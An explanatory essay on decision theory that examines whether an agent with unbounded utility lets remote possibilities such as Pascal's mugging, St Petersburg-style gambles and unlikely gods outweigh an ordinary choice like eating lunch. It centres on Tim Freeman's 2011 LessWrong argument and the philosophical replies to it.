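# Should an agent with unbounded utility let remote possibilities decide whether to eat lunch?

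## How can a remote possibility outweigh lunch?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. Its standard account, expected utility theory, works well for decisions such as whether to carry an umbrella or buy insurance. But if an agent recognises no limit to how good an outcome can be, a very improbable god or a very improbable effect on the far future can count for more in its decision than the food on the table. Tim Freeman objected to this strange consequence on the discussion site LessWrong in 2011, using the example of a hungry person and an apple.

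A credence is the probability an agent gives to a hypothesis, and a utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. To get an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Hájek and Jackson write in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that rationality requires choosing the option with the highest expected utility, if there is one.

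One of their everyday examples is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.25 in rain and assigns a utility of -8 to getting soaked and -1 to carrying an umbrella, whether or not it rains. Carrying it has an expected utility of -1, and leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.25 × (-8) + 0.75 × 0 = -2. So the agent carries the umbrella, even though the day will probably stay dry. This reasoning is ordinary, and the cases below use the same calculation with more extreme numbers.

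Utilities need a zero and a unit. Suppose going without an apple when mildly hungry is worth 0 and eating one is worth 1. If an outcome is worth 1,000, the agent would be indifferent between getting the apple for sure and having a one-in-a-thousand chance of that outcome.

Suppose the agent also has a credence of 10^-20 (one in a hundred billion billion) that a god will grant 10^30 units to anyone who skips the apple.

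| | The god exists (credence 10^-20) | No such god (credence almost 1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the apple | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast | 10^30 | 0 | 10^10 |

Fasting has ten billion times the expected utility of eating the apple, even though the agent knows that fasting will almost certainly bring nothing but hunger. If the agent were starving and the meal were worth a million units, fasting would still have ten thousand times the expected utility of eating.

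Giving the god zero credence would keep its payoff from outweighing lunch, because zero times any payoff is zero, but no evidence could then persuade the agent that the god exists. An agent who learns from evidence revises a credence by multiplying it by a factor that reflects how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence, and a credence of zero stays at zero whatever the factor. Suppose a voice from the sky claims to be the god and correctly predicts a series of fair coin flips, with trickery ruled out. Each correct prediction doubles the odds of the god against luck. An agent who started with a credence of 10^-20 reaches about 0.6 after 67 correct predictions in a row, while one who started at zero is still at zero after a million.

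This is why a credence of exactly zero looks dogmatic. Many philosophers have defended regularity, the norm that an agent should assign zero credence only to impossibilities. Hájek and Jackson extend this worry about dogmatism to claims that are either necessarily true or necessarily false. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is one or the other, but a reasoner with human limits should not be certain which.

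Regularity has limits. A radium atom might decay at exactly noon, yet the standard probability calculus assigns that instant a probability of zero because it spreads probability smoothly over a continuum of instants. So an agent can give something zero probability without thinking it impossible. But the zero for the atom follows from a well-supported account of how atoms decay, and it is hard to see what would justify a zero for the god. Choosing a smaller positive credence instead would avoid ruling the god out, but it would do little to justify eating lunch, since fasting is still worth 100,000 apples at a credence of 10^-25.

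### Three kinds of "infinite" value

The god in the table offers a finite payoff, and the expected utility of fasting is finite too. Discussions of infinity in this subject often confuse three things that behave quite differently.

An agent's utility is unbounded when its scale of value has no upper limit, even though every outcome has a finite value, just as every whole number is finite but there is no largest one. Such an agent cannot stop the god's offer from outweighing lunch by slightly lowering its credence in the god, because a better offer is always conceivable. If the agent lowers its credence to 10^-40, a god who grants 10^50 units for fasting brings the expected value of fasting back to 10^10 units.

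An infinite payoff is a single outcome, such as eternal bliss, that is worth more than any finite one. A gamble that pays either 10^30 units or nothing is exactly as good as the apple when the probability of winning is 10^-30. If the prize is eternal bliss, no probability makes the gamble exactly as good as the apple, because the gamble is better at every positive probability and worse at zero. The classical versions of expected utility theory rule out this jump with an axiom called continuity, so they exclude infinite payoffs. As Hájek and Jackson note, continuity is consistent with unbounded utility.

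The remaining case is a gamble whose payoffs are all finite but whose expected utility is infinite. The standard example is the St Petersburg gamble. Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem with a die in a letter of 1713, and Cramér simplified it to a coin in 1728. It is named after the journal of the St Petersburg academy, where Daniel Bernoulli discussed it in 1738. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the modern version. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and receives 2^n units of utility if that happens on flip number n.

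| First heads on flip | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 1 | 10 |
| n | 1/2^n | 2^n | 1 | n |

Each extra flip halves the probability and doubles the payoff, so every possible stopping point adds exactly one apple to the total. Because there is no last stopping point, the total passes every finite number. By the usual rule, the player should therefore give up any finite amount of utility to play once. Yet the player has a three-in-four chance of winning no more than four apples' worth, and the winnings are certain to be finite.

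Early versions of the game paid in money. Cramér and Daniel Bernoulli both answered that an extra coin is worth less to someone who already has many, which makes the expected utility of the money game finite. But larger prizes can make it infinite again. If utility grows as the square root of money, a banker can pay 4^n coins for a first head on flip n, which gives a utility of 2^n, the same as in the table. Modern authors avoid the problem by stating the prizes in utility from the start.

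Unbounded utility allows a gamble to have infinite expected utility, but not every gamble does. The fasting table contains one enormous finite payoff, so its total is finite. An infinite total needs infinitely many possible payoffs that grow fast enough to make up for their falling probabilities. Hájek and Smithson pointed out in 2012 that any positive probability of playing such a gamble gives an option infinite expected utility. So a credence of 10^-20 that skipping lunch will earn a ticket to the St Petersburg game gives fasting infinite expected utility, even without any possibility of eternal bliss.

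### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal's wager is the classic argument from an infinite payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* counts four arguments in the relevant passage of his unfinished notes, the *Pensées*. In the one usually called Pascal's wager, a person must wager for God or against. If God exists, wagering for God brings an infinitely happy life, and the other possible outcomes are all finite. Let p be the person's credence in God. The expected utility of wagering for God is then p × ∞ plus something finite, which is infinite for every p above zero, whether one half or 10^-20. The expected utility of wagering against is finite. If rationality requires some positive credence in God and the highest expected utility, the person should wager for God. When a god offers 10^30 units for fasting, the agent should eat the apple instead once its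 credence drops below 10^-30. When a god offers eternal bliss for fasting, the agent should fast at any credence above zero.

Pascal's mugging gets a similar result from finite payoffs. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows denote repeated exponentiation: 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of threes with that many levels, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger. A few symbols are enough to specify this number, so a hypothesis that contains it need not be very complicated. Yudkowsky worried that for an agent, perhaps an AI, that gives less credence to more complicated hypotheses, the payoffs would grow much faster than the probabilities shrank. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the case as a dialogue with smaller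 numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal's utility is unbounded and counts every happy day equally, and he has a credence of one in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise made that night. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which is worth 100 days in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

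Remote possibilities can enter the calculation even if no mugger makes wild claims. Hájek and Jackson point out that any random person in a crowd might, with some minute probability, reward the gift of a wallet as lavishly as the mugger promises to, without having promised anything. By the same calculation, Pascal should give his money away to strangers. (He might also have some credence in strangers who would punish the gift, and once all of these possibilities are included, it is hard to see how the calculation comes out.) The possibilities need not involve magic either. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger is in a quiet pub and wants a pint. The case rests on credences that Balfour considers realistic, about how everyday acts (eating lunch is one) could, with a minute probability, affect the long-term future of humanity.

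### Recklessness

What Pascal does in that alley has a general form, and its definition does not depend on expected utility theory at all. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory reckless if it has the following property:

> For any finite payoff x, however good, and any positive probability p, however small ...

Other writers, including Hájek and Jackson, call this fanaticism. The claim is that for any sure good and any tiny probability, some finite prize is large enough to make the long shot better. The prize needed depends on the good and the probability, so the agent does not take every long shot.

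An agent that ranks options by expected utility is reckless exactly when its utility has no upper limit. Take any sure payoff x with a positive value and any probability p above zero. If utility has no upper limit, some payoff y is worth more than 1/p times as much as x, so a chance p of getting y has a higher expected utility than x. Conversely, if the agent is reckless, then for every p, however small, some y is worth more than 1/p times as much as x. Since 1/p can be as large as one likes, the agent's utility has no upper limit.

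A story from Beckstead and Thomas suggests that even someone without a peculiar taste for gambling could end up in this position. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. That looks like an excellent trade. The devil then offers a hundred years at 0.999 × 0.999, and keeps making offers that multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap multiplies the expected years by 9.99. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 happy years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

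Each trade looked good, but the whole series gave up a sure year for almost certainly nothing. To avoid that result, an agent has to reject some trade of this kind however large the prize becomes, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity, or deny that a series of improvements always adds up to an improvement.

At a credence of 10^-20, any payoff above 10^20 units makes the reckless choice, fasting, better than eating the apple. If the god asked the agent to give up lunch every day for eighty years, about 29,000 meals worth one unit each, the payoff would only have to rise to about 3 × 10^24 units.

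## What did the 2011 argument about the apple and lunch claim?

Freeman's post, "St. Petersburg Mugging Implies You Have Bounded Utility", combined the St Petersburg gamble with Pascal's mugging. He made readers an offer, which he openly labelled false. If someone sent him a dollar and he turned out to be a god, he would stop time and flip a coin until it landed heads. If N tails came up first, he would put the universe into a state worth at least 2^N times as much to the sender as a dollar.

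Let D be the utility that the reader assigns to a dollar. The chance of N tails followed by a head is (1/2)^(N+1), and the payoff is at least D × 2^N. Each possible value of N therefore adds at least this much to the expected utility of paying:

(1/2)^(N+1) × D × 2^N = D/2

N can be any whole number from 0 up, so the total contains infinitely many terms of D/2 and exceeds every finite number. This assumes that Freeman is a god and means what he says, but as with the St Petersburg game, paying has infinite expected utility as long as one's credence in that is positive, even if it is only 10^-20.

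Freeman also designed the offer to take everything the reader had. Probably nothing would happen after the reader gave the first dollar. But the reader would still have some credence that Freeman was a god, so giving the second dollar would also have infinite expected utility, as would giving every dollar after that.

Freeman wrote that a reader who understood the argument and felt no urge to pay had bounded utility, was not really choosing by expected utility, or had perhaps found a flaw in the post. By 7 June 2011 nobody had sent him anything. One reader reported that his girlfriend had agreed to give a dollar, but he had locked himself out of PayPal. Any of Freeman's three explanations would account for the lack of payments, so it does little to support the one in his title.

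Even bounded utility would not guarantee that a reader keeps the dollar. Suppose that no outcome can be worth more to a reader than 2^K dollars' worth of utility, and let D be the reader's credence in the offer. Runs of up to K tails still contribute D/2 each, and all the longer runs together add another D/2, for a total of (K + 2) × D/2. If K is 10^21 and D is 10^-20, a dollar buys about five dollars' worth of expected utility, so the reader should still pay. The limit on utility would have to be low, not just finite, to prevent this. Shapley (1976), in *Lotteries and Menus*, had made a similar point about the original St Petersburg game. He argued that a version with bounded utilities can make valuing money in direct proportion to its amount look just as absurd, and that the paradox therefore leaves open whether utility can be unbounded.

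### From the dollar to the apple

Commenters raised many objections to the offer. Some wanted their credence in Freeman's powers to shrink faster than his promises grew, and others thought he was just as likely to do the opposite of what he promised. One commenter suggested that a universe run by Freeman would be so joyless that no outcome in it could be worth much. This objection is better than it may sound, because even if outcomes in general can be good without limit, there may be a limit to how good they can be under an all-powerful coin-flipper.

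The critic who pressed Freeman hardest objected that any act has some chance of ending in a gamble with infinite expected utility, so keeping the dollar has infinite expected utility just as sending it does. To rank a good chance of an infinite payoff above a poor one, the theory needs some addition, such as infinite numbers of different sizes. But with that addition, Freeman's implausibility counts against him. The agent could save its dollar for a more convincing mugger, or spend it on finding out where the best prospects lie. The critic allowed that Freeman's offer might win if he had shown that he could write his name on the Moon in asteroid craters or turn the Sun into cheese.

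Freeman conceded that an agent who took all the other bets into account would probably not send him the money. He thought the agent had lost anyway, because a dollar kept only in case a likelier god comes along is still unavailable for anything ordinary. He therefore turned from who would get the money to whether a hungry person with an apple can decide whether to eat it by thinking about the apple. He wrote that such a person should not have to weigh the risk that Tim is a god who disapproves of apple-eating against the risk that Carl is a god who promotes it. When the discussion returned to comparing infinities, he complained that he and his critic were talking past each other, because the critic was choosing between unlikely gods while he was trying to say that "it's eventually time to eat lunch".

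The apple is a better test than the dollar because the choice is trivial and nobody has made the hungry person a promise that could be discounted as suspicious. The commenter endoself answered that personal survival makes it much easier to please unlikely gods. Freeman replied that this missed the point, because he meant a choice between eating an apple and being slightly hungry.

Freeman did not set his argument out in steps, but it comes to something like this:

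1. An agent has unbounded utility and chooses the option with the highest expected utility.
2. It has some positive credence in many hypotheses on which eating or skipping an apple has vast consequences.
3. Those hypotheses make more difference to the comparison between eating and skipping than the taste of the apple and the agent's hunger do.
4. So the agent has to decide about the apple by considering unlikely gods.
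5. A sound way of making decisions would let a hungry person decide about an apple by considering hunger and apples.
6. So nobody should choose by maximising an unbounded utility function.

Premise 2 is easier to accept than the word "gods" suggests. By a likely god, Freeman and endoself meant a powerful AI that people might build one day. Freeman counted any improbable, slightly changed version of a likely god as an unlikely god, and today's small acts could affect the details of such an AI in countless improbable ways. Premise 3 is much more doubtful. Unbounded utility allows remote possibilities to dominate, but they won't if the agent's credences fall fast enough as the payoffs grow, or if the gods who favour eating exactly balance the gods who favour fasting. Freeman did not rule out either condition.

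The conclusion also has two versions. The post's title is a claim about people's actual utility functions, while the line about lunch is a claim about how a person should decide. Evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the other, since people might have unbounded utility and be worse off for it.

### Four charges against the agent

Freeman's complaint about this agent contains four separate charges, and an answer to one may leave the others standing.

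The simplest objection is that the agent makes bizarre choices. It sends its savings to a stranger on the internet, or goes hungry to please a god whose existence it gives a probability of 10^-20. A defender can answer this objection by showing that the agent would keep its savings and eat.

The agent can also fail by reaching no verdict. If eating and fasting both have infinite expected utility, the agent has no reason to prefer one to the other, or either to throwing the apple in a river. A later forum post, *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, derives this result from Pascal's wager. For every possible act there is a logically possible god who rewards exactly that act with infinite utility, so every act has infinite expected utility, even giving all one's money to a charity called Effective Evil. The post treats this as an argument against infinite utilities, "but not quite against unbounded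 ones". That is right if the gods' payoffs are infinite. But Freeman's offer has infinite expected utility even though each of its payoffs is finite, so an agent with unbounded utility can face the same tie if it takes such gambles seriously.

These two charges cannot both be true of the same choice. An agent whose options all tie isn't required to send Freeman its savings, so the technical objection seriously weakened his original post. He could still answer that the agent has a problem either way, because it can give no reason for eating lunch when all its options tie.

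Freeman's third charge was that the agent cannot complete the search. It would have to find and correctly weigh every way an apple might affect something of enormous value, and there are far too many. He predicted that a real person who tried would end up following whichever unlikely gods had come to mind in the last minute. Another commenter asked why the agent could not estimate, or even prove, that eating pleases more gods overall without considering each one. The commenter added that an AI built to work through possibilities by brute force should not consider only those it had recently noticed, because that would lead to trouble with any utility function.

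That reply works against the demand for a complete list, but a limit on utility does make it safer to leave hypotheses out. Suppose an agent rounds a credence somewhere below 10^-20 to zero. If the payoff is worth 10^30 apples, the agent could be neglecting up to 10^10 apples of expected utility, as a comment elsewhere in the thread pointed out more generally. If no outcome is worth more than a million apples, the same rounding neglects at most 10^-14 of an apple, though the agent would have to avoid rounding away so many hypotheses that their credences added up to something substantial. So Freeman had some reason to say that an agent with bounded utility can stop searching sooner, at least if the limit is low enough.

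The remaining charge is that the agent acts for the wrong reasons. Even if it searched perfectly, found that the gods on balance favour eating, and ate the apple, Freeman would still object. He thought the decision should depend on how the person feels about hunger and apples, and that if someone has to think about unlikely gods first, "something is broken". Proving that the agent always ends up eating lunch would therefore answer only the charge that its verdict is bizarre.

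### The replies, and Freeman's retreat

The critic thought Freeman was mixing up the question of what the most plausible version of an unbounded utility function would recommend with the question of whether such a function sensibly summarises what anyone values. He agreed with Freeman on the second question, saying that human behaviour and intuitions are usually better described by a bounded utility function and that his own was bounded. For instance, he preferred living forever to living 10,000 years, but only by a finite amount.

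The critic objected to the examples. Freeman's offer involved an infinite sum, a wildly implausible promise and a neglect of better opportunities, as well as unbounded utility, so its absurd result did not show which of these was to blame. The critic asked for a case in which bounded and unbounded utility functions rank different acts highest. Freeman answered that his offer was such a case if all but one of the competing gods were excluded. He made a large concession in admitting that he otherwise had no such case and did not expect to find one, because there were too many unlikely gods to list. The two kinds of agent can also disagree in the first section's example of a god who rewards fasting, but only because the table leaves out every other god.

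The critic also argued that lunch helps with every aim. A hungry agent is less likely to get what it wants, whether its aims are finite or infinite, so any theory that gives in to Pascal's mugging will still recommend lunch. Freeman said "maybe", since he could not rule out that some unknown interaction between guesses about gods would lead to bizarre behaviour instead. Another commenter asked Freeman to imagine an experiment showing that lunch makes people mentally slow in the afternoon. Someone working on a safe AI who thought the work mattered enormously might then reasonably skip lunch.

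Endoself rejected the idea that an agent should change what it values because the calculation is awkward, writing that the utility function is "not up for grabs". If someone cares about unlikely gods, endoself argued, Freeman had not shown that this was a mistake. Freeman accepted the slogan but pointed out that people cannot discover their utility function by introspection. Whether endoself acts roughly in line with some unbounded function is an empirical question, and Freeman invited endoself to pay attention during the next meal. People choosing food think about what they like or what is healthy, not about what a million possible gods might demand.

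What people notice while eating is weak evidence about whether their utility is bounded. Someone who looks at an apple and eats it is not multiplying small probabilities by utilities, bounded or unbounded. They may be eating from habit and maximising nothing, which was one of the possibilities Freeman's own post left open.

Endoself wanted unbounded utility because he or she thought it probable that the value of a world grows in direct proportion to the number of people in it, and did not want to exclude that view merely because current decision theory could not handle it. When Freeman asked whether any known decision theory gave reasonable results for such preferences, endoself admitted that none seemed to. Freeman thought this undermined the explanation, because nobody's choices can be predicted from a utility function without a rule for choosing. Another commenter noted an exception to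 the slogan, since people cannot choose their own utility function but can choose one for an AI they build. That commenter said the AI's function should be bounded if the problem has no practical solution.

Freeman ended his exchange with the critic by saying that he should "retreat and reconsider". He wanted to read more about Pascal's wager and to understand where infinite utilities conflict with the axioms of Leonard Savage, a statistician who had derived expected utility theory from conditions on an agent's preferences between acts. He also wanted to study an argument for bounded utility based on those axioms. A later forum post, *Utility need not be bounded*, disputes that argument. In Savage's system, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state of the world, and the post compares the problem of valuing all acts with that of measuring the size of every function on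 the real numbers.

### What can an intuition about apples show?

Freeman openly concluded that the decision procedure was broken because its inputs and outputs were ridiculous. Philosophers often test theories against cases this way, and there is nothing wrong with it in principle. But the agent's decision about the apple depends on its credences, its utility function and its rule for combining them. If the decision is absurd, at least one of these should change, and we can't tell which from the intuition about lunch.

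One commenter doubted that extreme cases reveal anything about a person's utility function. People have circular preferences between certain bets, and they usually blame faulty rules of thumb. The rules of thumb they use to estimate their utilities may also break down when the numbers get large enough. The apple gives Freeman a partial reply, because judging a familiar snack doesn't require anyone to imagine 10^30 units of anything.

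However, someone who thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the apple is poisoned should consider that before eating it, and people sensibly buy insurance against events with a probability below 1%. So unlikely consequences are not always irrelevant to lunch. Freeman needs the narrower claim that some consequences are too unlikely to matter however large they are, and at a probability of 10^-20 people have no track record that would give them much reason to trust their instincts.

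A defender of unbounded utility might also blame the mathematics. The forum post *Why I'm a fanatic* discusses gambles with infinite expected utility, where the winner will be disappointed by any payoff and want to trade it for another try. The post grants that this is weird, but explains it by noting that such a gamble's average payoff can be higher than any payoff it can actually give. A reply to the post questions whether the mathematics can be separated from the view. Most people accept, roughly, that if one option is better than another however some uncertain event turns out, it is better overall. The reply points out that the arguments for this principle with finitely many possibilities support it equally well with infinitely many, and that the infinite version implies bounded utility.

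Attributing the problem to infinity may help against Freeman's original offer, which depends entirely on an endless sum. But the agent still skips an apple when a god offers 10^30 units for doing so, even though that calculation has only two rows and no infinities.

The intuition is weaker evidence against unbounded utility if the alternatives also have strange consequences, and Beckstead and Thomas argue that they do. Timid theories, on which at some point no larger prize makes up for a slightly lower probability, tend to require implausibly extreme aversion to risk, and even on these theories an agent should take some long shots that look unreasonable. They can also make the best act depend on what happens in remote regions of space and time that the agent cannot affect. Suppose an agent cares about the total amount of good in the universe, but there is a limit to how much that total can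 matter. The closer the universe already is to the limit, the less any further good adds. To judge the value of a risky plan to feed a thousand people, the agent might then need to know how many happy lives there are in distant galaxies. Freeman did not have this kind of reasoning in mind when he told people to look at the apple.

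## Can the agent still rank its options once infinite payoffs are possible?

Philosophers discussing Pascal's wager had already objected that the agent reaches no verdict. Their version of the objection needs only one god, rather than a separate god to reward every possible act.

Pascal assumed that wagering for God is the only option with infinite expected utility. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, argued that this is false even if we grant Pascal all his premises. Suppose a person tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so tossing the coin has the same expected utility as wagering for God outright. The same is true of rolling a die and wagering for God only on a six, or resolving to wager only if a meteor quantum-tunnels through a mountain. Decision theorists call these plans mixed strategies because they leave the choice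 between acts to chance.

Jeffrey and Duff pointed out in the 1980s that tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God also has infinite expected utility. Hájek argued that the coin is unnecessary, because whatever people do now, they should give some positive probability to wagering for God in the end. This applies even to someone who goes for a beer to avoid thinking about the wager, or to a devil worshipper. So every act has infinite expected utility, and Pascal's argument gives nobody a reason to prefer one act to another.

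Expected utility also fails to rank eating the apple against fasting. Suppose the agent has a credence of 10^-20 that fasting earns eternal bliss, and that an agent who decides to eat has a one-in-a-million chance of fasting anyway, perhaps because the apple rolls down a drain. Deciding to fast then gives a chance of bliss of about 10^-20, and deciding to eat gives a chance of 10^-26. Multiplying either chance by an infinite payoff gives infinite expected utility. Sending Freeman the price of the apple also has infinite expected utility, since a person who can't afford an apple may well fast.

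Oddly, the agent could rank its options if the god offered a smaller, finite reward. If fasting earned 10^30 units instead of bliss, deciding to fast would be worth 10^10 units and deciding to eat about 10,001, so the agent should fast. Hájek noticed the same oddity in Pascal's case, where a large enough finite reward makes it rational to wager for God but an infinite one doesn't.

Hájek concluded that something must be wrong with decision theory or with this naive use of infinite utilities, because practical reasoning is surely not useless. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) attribute the problem to the arithmetic of ∞. Adding a finite number to ∞, or multiplying ∞ by a positive number, gives ∞. They compare three coin flips that all yield an infinite payoff on heads. On tails, the agent gains 10,000 units from the first, gets nothing from the second and loses 10,000 units on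 the third. A sensible agent prefers them in that order, but all three have infinite expected utility. If tails brings an infinite punishment instead, the calculation becomes ∞ − ∞, which is undefined even when the coin favours heads by nine to one.

Unbounded utility can cause the same trouble without any infinite payoff. In *Difference Minimizing Theory*, Meacham discusses the Petrograd game, which the philosopher Mark Colyvan introduced in 2008. It adds one unit of utility, say an apple, to every payoff of the St Petersburg game, so it is obviously the better game. But both games have infinite expected utility, so the standard rule permits the player to choose either.

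### The Pasadena game

*Vexing expectations* (Nover and Hájek, 2004) describes a game for which the usual calculation gives no answer at all, not even a tie at infinity. The game uses the same coin tosses as the St Petersburg game, but with different payoffs. If the first head comes on flip n, the player wins 2^n/n units when n is odd and loses that many when n is even.

| First heads on flip | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff | Running total |
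|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | -2 | -1/2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1/16 | -4 | -1/4 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 1/5 | 0.78 |

The running total swings up and down by smaller and smaller amounts and settles at the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. An agent who trusts this number should prefer an apple, worth 1, to a round of the game.

However, nothing about the game forces the agent to add up the rows in this order. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2011), in *Value without Absolute Convergence*, give the total for an order that takes two gains for every loss:

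(1 + 1/3 - 1/2) + (1/5 + 1/7 - 1/4) + (1/9 + 1/11 - 1/6) + ...

Every gain and loss still appears exactly once, with the same probability, but the total is now 1.5 times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 1.04. So the agent should give up the apple and play.

The agent can get any total it likes by reordering the terms. The gains alone (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 and so on) add up to infinity, and so do the losses, while the individual terms shrink towards zero. To reach 100, the agent adds gains until the sum passes 100, subtracts one loss, adds gains until the sum passes 100 again, and so on. The sum's distance from 100 shrinks along with the terms, so it settles at 100. The same method works for any other number, and by adding enough gains before each loss the agent can make the sum grow without limit. This is the Riemann rearrangement theorem. It doesn't apply to the St Petersburg game, where every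 term is positive and the total is infinite in any order.

An obvious reply is that the payoffs should be added in the order of the coin flips. Nover and Hájek deny that any order is privileged, but Lauwers and Vallentyne think that some orders can be better than others. They imagine a person who lives forever and has two good days, worth 1 each, for every bad day, worth -1. Counted day by day, the total grows without limit. But there are infinitely many days of each kind, so one could also count two bad days for every good one and arrive at minus infinity. Lauwers and Vallentyne say that only the first sum matters, because days come in a natural order. If the same values belonged to infinitely many people, there would be no such order. The possible results of a coin game don't follow one another in time either, since only one of them will happen, so Lauwers and Vallentyne look for a suitable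 structure in the payoffs and probabilities.

Under Kenny Easwaran's proposal, which Meacham describes, the agent ignores all gains and losses larger than some cutoff, calculates the expected utility of the rest, and finds the limit as the cutoff rises. For the Pasadena game the limit is 0.69, so the agent eats the apple. The rule needs a safeguard, because for some games whether the limit exists depends on where the agent puts the zero of its utility scale. The rule also adds to the standard theory. Hájek and Nover, in *Complex Expectations*, report Terrence Fine's proof that the standard axioms are consistent with any finite values for the Pasadena and St Petersburg games.

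Even an agent that refuses to play the Pasadena game faces the problem, because any option that gives the game a positive probability has no expected utility. Suppose the agent has a credence of 10^-20 that skipping lunch will lead to a round of the game. Every term in the sum shrinks by a factor of 10^20, but the gains still add up to infinity and so do the losses. Skipping lunch therefore has no expected utility. If eating might lead to the game too, the agent can't even call the two options tied, because neither has an expected utility.

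This may matter outside strange coin games. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) considers moral views that add up value impartially and are neutral about risk. He argues that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution over the value of humanity's future whose expected value is undefined, as in the Pasadena game. On those views, standard expected value theory would then never rank one real-world option above another. According to Wilkinson, several extensions of the theory proposed by other philosophers don't solve the problem, but a strong enough extension does, so these moral views might survive.

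### Infinite numbers of different sizes

The simplest way to break Hájek's tie is to choose the act most likely to bring the prize, as George Schlesinger proposed in 1994. The agent should then wager for God outright rather than toss a coin. In the lunch example, the agent fasts because a chance of 10^-20 is higher than a chance of 10^-26. Hájek grants that the principle is plausible at first sight, though Pascal never stated it.

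Hájek also gives a version that builds this priority into the values. Each option gets a heavenly score and an earthly score, and the apple counts toward the earthly one. The agent compares the heavenly scores first and uses the earthly scores only if the heavenly ones are exactly equal, just as the second letters of two words affect their order in a dictionary only when the first letters match.

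Schlesinger's principle doesn't cover infinite prizes of different sizes or infinite punishments. Chen and Rubio get a more general theory by replacing ∞ with the surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in the 1970s. Conway builds each number from two sets of earlier numbers, a left set and a right set, and the new number lies between them. Two empty sets give 0. A left set containing 0 and an empty right set give 1, and swapping the two sets gives -1. After infinitely many steps, the left set can contain 0 and all the positive whole numbers. If the right set is empty, this gives a number larger than all of them, which Conway called ω (omega).

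Unlike ∞, ω follows the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Half of ω is less than ω, ω + 1 is more than ω, and ω - ω is 0. The hyperreal numbers, from a branch of mathematics called nonstandard analysis, also include infinite numbers of different sizes, and some decision theorists have used them for similar purposes. Freeman's critic had additions of this kind in mind.

Suppose eternal bliss is worth ω, and the agent has the same chance p of getting it whether or not it eats. Eating then has an expected utility of pω + 1 and fasting has pω, so eating is better by 1, the value of the apple. Chen and Rubio make this point about Pascal, also using an apple. On Hájek's reading, Pascal thought salvation was the best thing possible and that adding a finite good to it would make no difference. Chen and Rubio doubt that it is rational to consider salvation without an apple just as good as salvation with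 one.

But the apple matters only if eating and fasting give exactly equal chances of bliss. If fasting raises the chance by just 10^-40, its expected utility is higher by 10^-40 × ω - 1. That difference is still infinite, so no finite benefit from eating could make up for it.

Chen and Rubio describe Theresa, who has a credence of 0.6 in Odin and 0.4 in Ra, each of whom offers an afterlife worth ω. She values every dollar equally, yet no amount of money from the Cult of Ra would persuade her to switch to Ra, even if her credence in Odin were only very slightly higher. They argue that her preferences make sense but do not fit a theory with only finite utilities. That seems right, but by the same reasoning she would go without food for the rest of her life if Odin demanded it.

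The surreal numbers also allow some infinite payoffs to be infinitely larger than others. In another of Chen and Rubio's examples, the agent has a credence of 0.5 in a Zeus who rewards only his followers and 0.1 in an Apollo who rewards only atheists. When the rewards are the same size, following Zeus is best. When Apollo's reward belongs to a much higher order of infinity, atheism is best, and would be even if the credence in Apollo were 10^-20. The original problem therefore returns among the infinite payoffs, because a mugger who can't persuade the agent with an offer of ω can offer ω^2 instead.

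An agent could also use infinitely small surreal numbers, such as 1/ω, as credences. If its credence that fasting earns ω is 1/(2ω), the offer is worth half an apple and the agent should eat. But this agent is almost as closed-minded as one with a credence of zero, because no finite run of correct predictions by the voice from the sky would turn an infinitely small credence into an ordinary one. The god could also raise the offer to ω^2, which makes fasting worth ω/2 at the same credence.

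Chen and Rubio limit their theory to cases with finitely many possible states, so it doesn't cover Freeman's original offer. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show that more exotic numbers can't remove this limit. They ask what sure thing would be exactly as good as a ticket for the St Petersburg game. Any finite amount is too little, because a version of the game that pays nothing after the first n flips is worth n units, and the full game is better than that for every n. Anything worth more than every finite amount is too much, because the ticket is certain to pay a finite amount and so will turn out worse. Every utility falls into one of these two groups, so the ticket can't have a utility, whether utilities are real, hyperreal or surreal numbers.

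### Comparing the options state by state

Colyvan's relative expectation theory avoids giving each option a number of its own. To compare two options, the agent takes the difference between them in every possible state of the world, multiplies it by the probability of that state, and adds up the results:

relative expectation of A over B = sum over all states s of P(s) × (utility of A in s - utility of B in s)

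If the total is positive, A is better. The Petrograd game beats the St Petersburg game by 1 because it pays one unit more in every state and the probabilities add up to 1.

Now suppose the agent has a credence of 10^-20 that a god will run a St Petersburg game for it this afternoon, whether or not the agent eats lunch.

| State | Probability | Eat | Fast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No game | 1 - 10^-20 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
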